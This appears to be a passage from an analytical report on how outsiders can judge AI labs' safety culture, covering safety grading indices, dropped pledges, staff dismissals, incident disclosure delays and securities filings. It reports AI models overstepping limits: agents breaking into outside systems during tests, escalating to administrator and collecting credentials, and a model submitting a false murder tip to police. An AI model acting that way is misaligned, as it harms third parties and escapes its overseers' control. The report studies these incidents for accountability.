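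Carolyn Merritt, who chaired the U.S. Chemical Safety Board, praised the panel's work as thorough, independent and credible in *Statement from Carolyn W. Merritt*. But the panel did not find enough information to settle one of the most important questions, whether BP had ever deliberately withheld money from safety to cut costs. Its terms of reference also barred it from assigning blame, and it wrote that its findings were not for use in court. That may have encouraged people to talk, but it made the findings less useful to a regulator who needed to prove a breach. The Board later called on BP to improve its incident reporting, adopt new safety indicators and appoint a director with expertise in process safety.

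### Boeing's managers and Boeing's staff

Congress ordered an expert panel review of Boeing in 2020, after two crashes of its 737 MAX killed 346 people. The panel began work in March 2023 and reported to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) in February 2024. Its report, *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes Expert Panel Review*, is based on more than 250 interviews, seven surveys, over 4,000 pages of company documents and meetings with staff at six sites.

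Boeing's written safety procedures followed the international and FAA frameworks, which would have reassured someone who read only the documents. But the procedures and training were complicated and kept changing, and many employees didn't understand their part in them. The panel described a "disconnect" on safety culture between senior management and everyone else.

An average score can hide a gap between managers and other employees. Suppose 20 managers give their company 6.5 out of 7 and the other 80 employees give it 4.5. The average is 4.9, the same as at a company where everyone answers 4.9. Anyone who receives a survey result from a lab should therefore ask for the scores by rank and department.

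Some of the doubters were Boeing employees whom the FAA lets check the company's work on its behalf. They questioned whether they could raise problems without retaliation (Koenig, 2024). Boeing had reorganised their management to make retaliation harder. The panel thought this an improvement, but noted that managers could still retaliate through pay and through the rankings that decide who is furloughed first. In a statement quoted in 6abc's *FAA finds aircraft maker's culture included safety 'gaps,' fear of retaliation*, Boeing replied that it had taken "important steps" to encourage staff to speak up and had more work to do.

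The review appeared more than five years after the first crash. In January 2024, while the panel was finishing its work, a section of fuselage blew out of a 737 MAX in flight. A review of an AI lab on that timetable would describe a company that had since changed.

### A central bank in the boardroom

Congress and BP each called in outsiders after a disaster. A regulator could examine culture routinely, although an earlier NRC review of research found that the role of regulators in fostering a strong safety culture "remains unclear". The Dutch central bank, De Nederlandsche Bank, began examining culture after the 2008 financial crisis by supervising how the people who run banks and insurers behave. Its team includes organisational psychologists, and its 2015 book *Supervision of Behaviour and Culture* describes the method.

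The supervisors begin with a particular risk, such as a board that never challenges its chief executive. They read minutes and policies, send out questionnaires, interview directors and staff, and sit in on board meetings, looking for a pattern that appears in several of these sources. Suppose the minutes record that a board approved a large takeover without discussion. In separate interviews, three directors admit they had doubts. At the meeting the supervisors attend, the chief executive speaks first on every item and nobody disagrees. Together, this evidence makes a fairly good case that the board would also fail to challenge the next bad decision, though no single piece would prove much. The supervisors put their findings to the board, ask for changes and later check whether the board has made them.

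This approach doesn't need a pass mark or a large sample of banks. It also comes closer than a survey to observing what people do when safety and profit conflict, because the supervisors can watch directors make decisions. However, directors may behave better with a supervisor in the room, and the conclusions depend heavily on the supervisors' judgement. The conclusions are also hard to test. If a bank changes its practices and nothing goes wrong, the supervisors may have prevented a failure or may have been mistaken about the danger.

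The central bank relies mostly on persuasion and keeps its findings about individual banks confidential. A regulator that did the same with AI labs might learn a good deal about their culture, but investors would still not know what it had found.

### Coached, frightened and rewarded answers

All of these methods depend on honest answers from people who may have reasons not to give them. Managers can coach staff before a survey, or let them know that a good result would please head office. INPO's survey reduced the scope for this by choosing people at random, though it also asked senior managers at each site to announce the survey and encourage people to take part. Even without coaching, people tend to rate themselves too favourably. The survey's statements about personal responsibility scored highest, at 6.54 out of 7, but were the poorest guide to a plant's performance. Surveys can address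 this by asking people about their colleagues and managers instead.

Fear is harder to deal with because it can distort both the survey scores and the accident counts. Frightened staff may give cautious answers in the survey and keep quiet about accidents, so the worst workplaces can have respectable scores and low injury counts. Beus and colleagues cite a 2009 audit by the US Government Accountability Office suggesting that employees left up to two-thirds of workplace injuries and illnesses unreported, for reasons that included fear of discipline and of losing valued incentives. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *The Nuclear Regulatory Commission and Safety Culture* (2017) reports that numerous surveys of the regulator's own employees found an unacceptably high share who feared reprisals.

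Tying rewards to a safety measure can also make the measure less accurate. If a team gets a bonus for a month without injuries, a worker who reports a sprained wrist costs all of her colleagues money, so the recorded injury rate falls even if the number of injuries doesn't. A safety climate score would become unreliable in the same way if it decided managers' pay or a lab's permission to launch. Some companies try to avoid this by rewarding people for reporting hazards, but then staff have a reason to file trivial reports. Using several measures at once is probably safer, because it is harder to manipulate a survey, the repair records and 250 interviews at the same time.

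American aviation has the best-known scheme for reducing people's fear of being punished for reporting mistakes. Since 1976, pilots, air traffic controllers and others have been able to report near misses to NASA, which has no power to punish them. The FAA generally waives the penalty for an accidental breach of the rules if the person reported it within ten days. NASA removes the names of people and companies before it publishes a report, so outsiders can read what went wrong but can't use the reports to compare airlines' safety cultures.

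## What evidence of safety culture AI labs already give off, and what they could report

Outsiders judge an AI lab's safety culture from what the lab publishes and from what its staff, critics and victims make public. Two organisations use some of this material to grade labs. Their grades mostly reflect what labs write and disclose, and are often less informative than the underlying evidence, such as promises labs have dropped, launches they have delayed, people they have dismissed and accidents they have reported.

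### Grading the documents

A *safety framework* is a lab's published policy on which risks it tests for and what it does at given levels of risk. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025, revised 2026), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the frameworks of twelve companies against 65 criteria, giving each company between 0 and 100 per cent on each. Three of the criteria concern culture:

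- *Tone from the top* requires wording that shows a strong commitment to managing the risks of the company's models.
- *Risk culture* requires a promise to build one, or some of its ingredients, such as training and safety drills.
- *Speak-up culture* requires clear whistleblowing procedures and a commitment to staff who report breaches.

The three count equally. Culture makes up a tenth of the governance mark, and governance is a quarter of the total, so culture accounts for 2.5 per cent of a company's overall score. That can still affect the ranking. Anthropic came first with 34 per cent and OpenAI second with 33. Anthropic scored 63 per cent on culture and OpenAI 20, and that difference adds about 1.1 points overall, roughly Anthropic's entire lead.

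Culture scores ranged from 3 per cent for Meta to 63 per cent for Anthropic. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, came a surprising second with 58 per cent. It got half marks for tone because it wrote that it "seriously considers safety and security", and half marks for risk culture, partly because it might survey employees about future developments in AI. On whistleblowing, it got three-quarters of the marks for promising to protect whistleblowers. OpenAI got only a quarter, because its framework mentions a whistleblowing policy but doesn't promise to protect the people who use it from retaliation.

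Stelling and colleagues also note that xAI released its Grok 4 model without a model card, the usual summary of a model's tests, although its framework had promised to share test results. They took each document at face value and warn that, without independent audits, outsiders can't tell whether a lab is more or less careful than its document suggests. The researchers may also have had a conflict of interest, because they did the work at SaferAI, a non-profit that had helped the Emirati company G42 write its framework, and G42 came third on culture.

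The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) draws on broader evidence. The institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, gathered company documents, press reports and answers to a 35-question survey, which five of the nine companies returned. Seven outside experts then graded the companies using 37 indicators. One of the four indicators for governance is reporting culture, meaning whether staff feel they can safely raise concerns. The experts judge it from leaders' behaviour, outside evidence and past cases.

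| Company | Culture score, Stelling and colleagues | Governance grade, Future of Life Institute | Overall score out of 4.3, Future of Life Institute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 63% | B | 2.66 |
| xAI | 58% | F | 0.65 |
| OpenAI | 20% | C | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | 12% | C− | 2.01 |
| Meta | 3% | D+ | 1.32 |

Apart from xAI, both organisations rank the four companies in the same order. That would happen by chance one time in 24, so the agreement is mildly reassuring. A record matters most for xAI, where the Future of Life Institute found no evidence of a meaningful safety team.

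The institute's experts also found that practice fell short of policy at several companies. At Meta, for example, the whistleblowing policy got reasonable marks, but the company had enforced an agreement that barred a person from criticising it. The experts disagreed about DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral. Some thought there was little to evaluate, while others counted the lack of reported retaliation in the companies' favour, though it may only mean that staff were afraid to complain.

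The index has other weaknesses as a measure of culture. Companies gain credit on one indicator for answering the institute's own survey, and on another for endorsing a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe. A careful lab could refuse to do either. The evidence also stops at 3 June 2026, before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The institute concedes that it may undervalue safety culture because it focuses on practices it can document.

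### Promises that labs drop

Stelling and colleagues graded version 2.2 of Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. That version committed the company to stop training more capable models if it could not put adequate safeguards in place. The third version, released in February 2026, dropped the commitment to pause regardless of what competitors did. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic now commits only to considering a pause, depending on its competitors' behaviour.

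One of the institute's reviewers thought this retreat had undermined safety frameworks across the industry. But the institute found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or voided similar pledges. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) described the findings as a sign that the voluntary system was weakening before governments had built a durable replacement.

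Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended the change in October in a public reply to Nathan Calvin, who investigates AI companies on behalf of AI safety. According to *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Amodei argued that the company needed the flexibility. His broader strategy is to stay at the frontier and show rivals that they can build AI responsibly, which would probably end if Anthropic paused alone for long. But every lab can make this argument, and if each will pause only when the others do, the promise to pause no longer distinguishes a careful lab from a careless one.

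A promise to pause is relevant to culture because it settles in advance what a lab will do when safety conflicts with speed. Anthropic's managers withdrew theirs, which showed that they wanted to keep the decision open, but not how they would make it. Outsiders have one less reason to expect caution from Anthropic, but the withdrawal doesn't prove that the lab is careless.

The timing of xAI's changes looks worse. Its draft framework set specific thresholds for dangerous abilities. Grok 4, released in July 2025, exceeded the thresholds for hacking, and the final framework in August left the thresholds out. The changes may have an innocent explanation. Stelling and colleagues point out that when a company changes its framework without giving reasons, outsiders can't easily tell whether it has learned something or lowered its standards. They treat Anthropic's change as one that was explained.

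Simply counting broken promises would also favour companies that make none. DeepSeek has no published framework, so it has nothing to weaken.

### Choices that cost money

Amodei answered Calvin's criticisms with a list of choices that he said had been good for safety and expensive for Anthropic. They included supporting a California AI safety law, using strict filters against biological weapons, delaying a model called Mythos, clashing with the Pentagon and refusing to sell to companies based in China. Mowshowitz agrees that these choices were very expensive, but thinks that other legitimate considerations forced Anthropic to make several of them.

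The cost of a delay matters because a careless lab would be reluctant to lose revenue just to look careful. In the earlier example, a one-month delay loses $560 million. A careless lab might still delay a launch for another reason, such as a shortage of chips, and call it caution.

A safety delay is therefore stronger evidence that a lab is careful if careless labs rarely announce one. Suppose an outsider thinks a lab is equally likely to be careful or careless. If careful labs delay half their launches for safety, and careless labs claim to do so for a fifth of theirs, one announced delay raises the chance that the lab is careful from 50 to 71 per cent. If careless labs make that claim for two-fifths of their launches, the chance rises only to 56 per cent.

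Anthropic had a plausible reason to delay Mythos, because the model had found thousands of previously unknown security flaws across nearly every major operating system and browser. But the danger was so obvious that a lab interested only in profit might have delayed it too, for fear of lawsuits or a government ban. A delay over a problem that only the lab's own testers had noticed would be better evidence of safety culture, but outsiders are much less likely to hear about it.

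The safety work a lab postpones can also be evidence of its culture. In the Future of Life Institute survey, OpenAI disclosed that outside testers had finished their work only after a period of broad internal use. That looks like a preference for speed, and models in internal use can do damage, as Hugging Face discovered. However, OpenAI was the only company to disclose how its outside testing related to internal use. Critics who hold this answer against it should consider that the other companies may do the same or worse.

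### Three dismissals at OpenAI

On 1 October 2026 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026), the alleged reason was that they had shared confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. The three denied wrongdoing in an open letter a week later.

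Chan (2026) reported both accounts for the Associated Press in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*. OpenAI said an investigation had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information. It called this a breach of trust, said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", and gave no further details.

Korbak wrote that the reason he heard for his dismissal was how he had communicated with METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. OpenAI itself had brought in METR to investigate the Hugging Face break-in, and Korbak said talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on keeping AI systems open to monitoring. The letter says he took care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it, and he believes OpenAI dismissed the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

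Outsiders can't decide between these accounts without seeing what the three sent and what the policies allowed. Knowing how OpenAI has treated similar lapses by sales or product staff would help them even more in judging the culture. If it dismisses those staff too, it is strict about secrecy across the company. The researchers' complaint is much more convincing if OpenAI is strict only with people who talk to a safety evaluator.

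Even if OpenAI had good grounds for the dismissals, they could discourage other staff from speaking up. The researchers wrote that their former colleagues had become "afraid to speak and operate" in ways that had been normal a week before. They are not neutral witnesses, and an anonymous survey of remaining staff would be better evidence. David Robinson's resignation over OpenAI's culture in the same month gives their account some support, since he left by choice.

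### Worried staff

On 24 November Axios reported, in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*, that many employees at the two companies no longer believe the labs can safely release their strongest internal models. Both companies hold models far more powerful than their public ones, and have struggled to contain or control them in tests. Some insiders think the problem is fixable, while others want training to stop.

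The report is important evidence about the danger, but it is harder to use as evidence about culture, partly because we don't know what share of staff "many" represents. Fifty worried employees would seem like a lot to a reporter, but they would be less than 1 per cent of Anthropic's staff. The people who talk to reporters are also rarely typical.

Worry may also be a good sign, like the questioning attitude in the American nuclear survey. A lab whose employees argue about whether to release a model probably has a better safety culture than one with an equally dangerous model and no argument. How managers respond is more informative than the worry itself. OpenAI told Axios that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that it might slow down or hold back, and that keeping a model internal does not make it safe. Outsiders can check later whether either company slowed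 down.

### The false tip to the Philadelphia police

On 18 July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 was doing an exercise in which it had to invent and carry out tasks for randomly selected web pages. One page was on PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, where the Philadelphia police collect information about open cases. *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (Anderson, 2026) reports that Claude filled in a form indicating that it might know something about an unsolved murder.

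The tip was marked as spam, so it probably did little damage. The case is useful because outsiders can date the events.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the tip |
|---|---|---|
| 18 July | Claude submits the tip | 0 |
| 7 October | Anthropic notifies the police | 81 |
| 9 October | Anthropic publishes a report on this and similar cases | 83 |

The police called the delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable" (Fortune, *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip*, 2026). That delay has two parts with different causes. Detection time depends mostly on know-how and on how much a lab spends on monitoring, while the time from detection to notification depends more on the lab's priorities.

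If Anthropic took 81 days in total to find the tip and tell the police, what that shows about its culture depends on how the time was divided. If finding the tip took 75 days and telling the police took six, its monitoring would be poor, but its staff would have owned up quickly. It would be much worse evidence about its culture if staff found the tip in six days and then took 75 to tell the police.

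Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) covers four types of behaviour, including cases on federal, state and local government websites. Anthropic says that it briefed the White House and notified every agency involved. Slow notification can have a decent explanation, since investigating the cases together makes for a better report. But the victims don't need to wait for that report, and a lab that put them first would tell each one as soon as it knew.

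Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes an incident in which the delay before detection is easier to separate from the delay before disclosure. In January 2026, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 gained access to an outside company's real system during a hacking test. Anthropic's first search for such incidents covered about 141,000 transcripts (records of what a model did) but missed this one. Staff found it in August while collecting transcripts for METR, and Anthropic disclosed it on 9 September. Detection took about seven months, and disclosure followed less than six weeks later. Without METR's review, the incident might have gone undetected for longer.

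Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million of them, which Claude reviewed, and the search found no further incident of similar severity. A search like this is a sign of diligence, but it can make a lab's figures look worse. Suppose a lab detects eight incidents after two days each, then searches its old records and finds two more from 200 days earlier. Its average detection time rises from two days to almost 42, whereas it would have stayed at two without the search. The median, the middle value when the times are in order, is two days either way.

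How a lab reacts to an incident is also evidence of its safety culture. Anthropic suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations, which must make some of them less realistic. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes new software that detects when a model tries to escape a test environment, blocks the attempt, ends the task and alerts a person.

Anthropic's explanations have been less impressive. Calvin complained, among other things, about a letter to Congress in which the company attributed the earlier hacking incidents to a misconfigured test rather than to the model's goals. Anthropic later retreated from that position, and Amodei accepted that the company could have handled the matter better.

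The Philadelphia case also shows why it matters who judges how serious an incident is. Anthropic described the real-world impact of its cases as minimal, but the police spoke of real victims and grieving families. Anthropic also did not name the organisations involved, partly at their request. The public could connect the tip with Philadelphia because the police issued their own statement, which appears in CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"*. A short list of incidents is weak evidence of a good culture when the lab alone decides what counts as serious and what to leave out.

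### Ten figures a lab could publish

Anthropic already publishes a safety report with each new model and a risk report every three to six months, so a lab like it could include regular figures about its own practice in these reports. The most useful figures would record what people did when safety meant giving something up. The table lists ten proposed figures. *Embedded evaluators*, mentioned in the table, are outside assessors who work inside a lab with nearly the same access as employees.

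| Indicator | Definition | Data needed | How a lab could game it | Who could check it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time to internal report | Median and longest time from an incident to its first entry in the incident log | Incident log, transcripts | Start the clock at discovery, or class awkward incidents as ordinary bugs | An auditor who traces a sample back to the transcripts |
| Time to disclosure | Median and longest time from the log entry to telling those affected, and to telling the public | Incident log, dated notices | Make the log entry late, or leave out the slowest cases | Those affected, who know when they heard |
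| Incidents the lab found itself | Share of incidents that staff or monitoring software found before an outsider reported them | Source of each log entry | Log many trivial finds | Outsiders who have reported incidents |
| Launches changed by safety review | Share of planned launches that a review delayed, altered or stopped | Dated launch plans, review decisions | Set an unrealistic date, then "delay" the launch | An embedded evaluator |
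| Overruled objections | Share of written safety objections that managers overruled | Review papers, launch decisions | Press reviewers to drop objections before writing them down | A board committee that interviews reviewers in private |
| Concerns raised and resolved | Concerns per 100 staff per year, and the share resolved in the view of the person who raised them | Register of concerns, follow-up questions | Encourage trivial concerns that are easy to resolve | An auditor who contacts a sample of staff in confidence |
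| Resources for safety | Share of research staff and of computing power devoted to safety | Payroll, computing logs | Relabel ordinary product work as safety | An auditor using one definition for all labs |
| Turnover of safety staff | Yearly resignations and dismissals, shown separately, as a share of safety staff, with the same figures for other researchers | Payroll, staff lists | Transfer people to another team before they leave | An auditor, with help from former staff |
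| Staff survey | Anonymous answers by rank and department, with the response rate | Questionnaires | Coach staff, or leave out unhappy teams | An outside firm that chooses the sample and holds the answers |
| Record of commitments | Number of public safety promises kept, missed, weakened or withdrawn, with reasons | Old and new versions of each policy | Make promises too vague to break | Anyone with archived copies |

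The two imaginary labs from the beginning are a good test of the table. At the first lab, the engineer delayed the launch, so it counts as one that safety review changed. At the other, she only wrote a note. If the lab treats the note as a formal objection, it must report that managers overruled her. If it can simply file the note, it reports no delays and no overruled objections, and looks like a lab where nothing went wrong. The figures therefore depend on a rule that somebody must answer every written safety doubt in writing before the launch.

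Some of the figures are ambiguous on their own. If the number of concerns raised at OpenAI fell after the October dismissals, staff might have fewer worries or might be more afraid to voice them. A survey could ask whether they would take a concern to an outside evaluator, although surveys of small teams are unreliable. Turnover among safety researchers needs to be compared with turnover among other researchers. A lab that loses a fifth of its safety researchers in a year may have a problem with its culture, but if it loses a fifth of its other researchers as well, the more likely cause is a rival offering more money.

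Most of these numbers would be too small for ranking labs. Suppose safety review changes three of a lab's 12 launches in a year, or 25 per cent. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the lab's underlying rate would run from about 5 to 57 per cent. The right rate is also unclear, since a lab that has to change every launch may have excellent reviewers or terrible products. A paragraph on each of the three changed launches, explaining what the reviewers found and what the lab did about it, would be more useful than the percentage.

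Time to disclosure and the record of commitments are the easiest measures to start with, because outsiders can check much of both without the lab's help. The count of overruled objections would reveal the most about culture but requires the most access. OpenAI's framework allows its leaders to override its Safety Advisory Group, and the Future of Life Institute wants OpenAI to remove that power. If OpenAI published how often its leaders had used the power, and for which launches, outsiders would know whether it mattered in practice.

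## What securities filings tell investors about safety

A lab that publishes safety figures by choice can stop when they turn bad, but a listed company has less freedom over what it discloses. It must file a prospectus before it first sells shares to the public, then annual and quarterly reports, and investors can sue over a false or missing fact. Anthropic became subject to these rules in November 2026, and its first annual report is due by the end of March 2027.

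### From a test to an annual report

Suppose a listed lab's AI agents escape from a test and damage another company's systems. The clean-up costs the lab $40 million, the other company sues, and three of the 12 people on the containment team resign. Regulation S-K, a Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) rulebook, sets out what companies must tell investors besides their accounts. Four of its items could cover these facts.

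| Part of the filing | What it must cover | What might appear |
|---|---|---|
| Risk factors (Item 105) | Material factors that make the shares risky | A warning that agents have escaped and may do so again |
| Management's discussion (Item 303) | Known trends and uncertainties reasonably likely to have a material effect on results or finances | The $40 million, if it is large for the lab or likely to recur |
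| Human capital (Item 101) | Number of employees, and measures that managers use to run the business, if material | Staff turnover, if managers track it |
| Legal proceedings (Item 103) | Material lawsuits, including those the company knows a government is planning | The other company's suit |

Lawyers and finance staff write the annual report, usually with a committee that decides what to disclose. If the engineer who notices the escape only writes a note, they may never hear of it. In 2023 the games company Activision Blizzard paid $35 million to settle SEC charges, one of which was that it had no proper system for collecting staff complaints of workplace misconduct, so its managers couldn't judge whether there was anything to disclose. Activision neither admitted nor denied the charges. A lab whose testers have no set way to report problems to its lawyers might face a similar case.

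The human capital item is a weak source of information about safety culture, though it looks like the natural place for it. The SEC added the item in 2020 without defining human capital, and beyond headcount a company has to report only measures that its managers already use. A lab might therefore have to publish how many of its red team leave each year, but only if it already tracks the figure.

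Companies must also report a material hack within four business days of deciding that it is material. The SEC wrote that rule in 2023 to tell investors about attacks that endanger the company's own systems and data. It could have covered the July break-in at Hugging Face if that company were listed, but it wouldn't cover a lab whose agents broke into somebody else's computers and left the lab's own unharmed.

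### When an unlikely disaster counts

Nearly all of these items depend on *materiality*, the legal test of whether a reasonable investor would consider a fact important. In 1976 the Supreme Court gave the test its modern form, under which a fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that it would have significantly changed the "total mix" of information available to investors.

*Basic v. Levinson* (1988) extended the test to events that may never happen. Basic, an industrial company, denied three times that it was in merger talks and then announced a merger. Shareholders who sold after the denials missed the higher price. The Court held that the importance of the talks depended on both the probability of a merger and its magnitude for the company. A merger is about the biggest thing that can happen to a small company, so talks could be material even if they were likely to fail.

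The Court didn't prescribe a formula, but the natural first step is to multiply the probability of an event by its size. The imaginary lab from earlier had a 1 per cent chance each year of an accident that would do $500 billion of damage, of which it could pay $100 billion. Its expected loss is therefore 1 per cent of $100 billion, or $1 billion a year. Most investors would want to know about that, so the risk of an accident belongs in the filing.

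It is much less clear that the lab would have to disclose that its safety practice had got worse. Suppose it quietly scraps the safety programme that had halved the risk. That harms the public but, by the earlier arithmetic, adds about $5 billion to the lab's value, or a third of 1 per cent for a company of Anthropic's size. In guidance from 1999, SEC staff discussed a common rule of thumb that errors in the accounts below 5 per cent are immaterial. They warned companies not to rely on the percentage alone, and a court might well think that investors would care about managers who scrapped a safety programme in secret. But a lawyer could argue in good faith that the lab needn't disclose the change.

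The probability is also unknown. If it is 0.01 per cent rather than 1 per cent, the expected loss falls from $1 billion a year to $10 million.

Management's discussion has a different threshold, which excludes most catastrophes. The SEC said in 1989 that the balancing test in *Basic* doesn't apply there. An uncertainty must be "reasonably likely" to have a material effect, which means more than remote but not necessarily more likely than not. A 1 per cent chance of disaster would probably not qualify, however large the disaster. Companies instead describe it among the risk factors, where they don't have to put a figure on it.

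Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, puts the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10 and 25 per cent, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*. Even 10 per cent of the company's $1.49 trillion value at the offering price would be $149 billion. But his estimate is for AI in general, so an investor can't avoid the risk by buying another company's shares, and it was already public. Repeating it in a prospectus would hardly change the total mix of information available to investors. Facts about how a particular lab tests and contains its own models could change it more.

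### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic published its prospectus on 26 October 2026. Its risk section is 69,800 words long, according to *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026). The risk section in Meta's prospectus had 15,600 words. Risks take up 93 of the 335 pages in Anthropic's prospectus, according to *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026), compared with 38 of more than 250 pages for SpaceX, the rocket company that owns xAI.

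The length of a risk section is weak evidence of either danger or candour. People who buy shares in an offering can sue over a material error without proving that the company meant to deceive them. In 1995 Congress gave companies some protection for forecasts that carry proper warnings, but not for forecasts made in initial public offerings. Lawyers therefore tend to warn about everything they can think of. The second-longest risk section in Mills's comparison, at 50,400 words, came from Quantinuum, a quantum computer maker that has so far caused little public alarm.

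Some disclosures are still unusually direct. Anthropic disclosed that four of its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems during hacking tests. Mills reports that in one case a model found a password, used it to become an administrator, collected more credentials, changed settings and saw somebody's personal information. Anthropic said it had found no evidence that the models pursued goals beyond their assigned tasks or tried to evade oversight.

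The company also wrote that its safeguards "have been and may in the future again be circumvented", as quoted in ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026). The words "have been" matter legally. In 2021 a federal appeals court allowed shareholders to sue Alphabet over filings that described privacy failures as a possibility when staff had already found a bug that exposed users' data. Alphabet later settled for $350 million. The risk factors section is one of the few places where securities law pushes a company to admit that something has already gone wrong.

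Anthropic's wording is more evasive about the largest danger. The company wrote that "concerns have been raised both within our organization and by other researchers" that advanced AI could pose catastrophic or existential risks. Mowshowitz noticed the passive voice. He thinks the company plays down both the danger and its willingness to pay for safety so that it sounds as much like a normal business as possible. Given its public record, Anthropic could have written that its founders believe this. Investors can't tell from the sentence how many people inside the company are worried or what managers did about it.

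Investors can learn something about culture from passages on other subjects. Anthropic's models do a growing share of its coding and research, including safety research, and Nolan reports that the company warns misaligned models could undermine that work. Anthropic also expects that it may become less able to measure how well its models are aligned. Chakravorti found an acknowledgement that human oversight can fail under pressure to be productive. He would like companies to state who checks the AI, and whether those people have the time, records and authority to overrule it. An outsider would learn more about culture from those disclosures than from anything in the founders' letter, which calls Anthropic "a deeply values-driven organization".

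Anthropic concedes that its models' abilities may advance faster than its safety measures. An investor would want to know what the lab would do then. Mowshowitz interprets the prospectus to mean that Anthropic will accept embedded evaluators but will slow down only if the whole industry does.

Safety also appears as a commercial liability. Anthropic warns that its dispute with the Pentagon over safeguards against mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons could do it "significant reputational harm" however the courts rule. The courts have split so far. A district court largely sided with Anthropic in August, and an appeals panel upheld the Pentagon's designation in September.

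The numbers in Anthropic's filing are mostly about business. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) lists more than 11,900 customers that each brought in at least $100,000 over the previous year, $5.0 billion of computing bought at short notice in one quarter, and $895.4 billion of purchase commitments and leases. Judging by press accounts, the safety passages contain few numbers. Journalists who read the filing reported no figures for the safety budget, the number of safety staff or how many of them leave.

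No rule requires those figures, and the budget would be hard to define. Anthropic explains in *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) that it keeps its safety research inside the business because the work has commercial value as well as public benefit. A researcher who works out why a model lies may be making it both safer and easier to sell. A lab could still choose a definition, publish it and stick to it. In the same announcement, Anthropic committed 5 per cent of its shares to a new fund for the public good, subject to stockholders' approval. Those shares would be worth roughly $75 billion at the offering price.

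One safety disclosure was specific enough for outsiders to follow up. A week after filing the first version, Anthropic added in its *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) that it "may imminently meet" a threshold in its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. The threshold is for "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI", and Rijo explains that reaching it would trigger extra safety rules. Because the framework defines the term, outsiders can later ask whether Anthropic met the threshold, when it said so, and whether the extra rules took effect.

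### The Public Benefit Report

As a Delaware public benefit corporation, Anthropic has a reporting duty that most listed companies don't. At least every two years, it must give its stockholders a statement on how it has promoted its public benefit and the interests of the people its conduct affects. The statement must include the board's objectives, the standards the board chose for measuring progress, objective facts based on those standards, and an assessment of how well the company met the objectives. Delaware doesn't require the company to publish the statement or have anyone check it.

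Anthropic has gone further than the law requires by publishing a report and promising one every year. In her foreword to Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026), Daniela Amodei writes that she wouldn't expect anyone to take the company's progress "on faith", and promises "concrete proof". She reports, among many other figures, that security researchers used Claude to find more than 33,000 serious flaws in widely used software, and that the World Health Organization's Africa office now produces its report on an Ebola outbreak in under an hour instead of up to a day.

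Chakravorti repeats a criticism from the *Los Angeles Times* that Anthropic's disclosures describe "effort rather than results". This is a little unfair to the foreword, since finding a flaw and finishing a report are results. But they are evidence that Claude is useful, and don't show how the company behaves when safety would require it to give something up.

The choice of goals partly explains the problem. Anthropic's *Public Benefit Report* page lists five "pillars". The first is that "The technical problems of AI safety are solved", and the second is that safe practice becomes universal and is backed by law. These are goals for the whole world that no company could achieve alone, so a company can mainly report its contribution. Anthropic could pass or fail a narrower standard, such as telling victims of an incident within a week.

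On the same page, Daniela Amodei writes that building AI safely "isn't a niche concern or a competitive differentiator". She said at the Nasdaq in November that a safety-first culture set the company apart. Perhaps she meant that safety shouldn't set a lab apart but currently does.

Only stockholders can sue to enforce the duty to balance profit against other interests, and in a listed company they need to hold at least 2 per cent of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. At $83 a share, $2 million is about 24,100 shares. Receiving a false tip from Claude, as the Philadelphia police did, would not give someone a claim under this law.

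### Why careful companies stay vague

American courts distinguish checkable statements from *puffery*, praise so general that no reasonable investor would rely on it. Puffery can cover statements about compliance, as a case against the health insurer Cigna shows. Cigna had told investors that it had policies and procedures for complying with the law, and its code of ethics praised integrity. In 2016 the US government barred the company from enrolling new customers in some Medicare plans because of serious compliance failures. Shareholders sued, but in 2019 an appeals court upheld the dismissal of their case and called the company's statements "a textbook example of 'puffery'".

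The court's view fits the finding by Guiso and colleagues that the values companies advertise have no significant link with performance. The founders' phrase about a values-driven organisation would very likely count as puffery too, as would much of what Anthropic's opponents write. Shortly before the offering, Oliver Hart, Lawrence Lessig, Steven Pinker and many others signed *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which declares that Anthropic is not a safe AI company and accuses it of using "safety branding to court investors" while weakening its pledges. The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) also endorsed the statement. A court could examine whether a particular pledge had changed, but it would have no agreed way of deciding whether a company is a safe AI company. Mowshowitz's description of Anthropic's safety culture as "relatively strong (but I think still inadequate)"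 could not support a lawsuit either.

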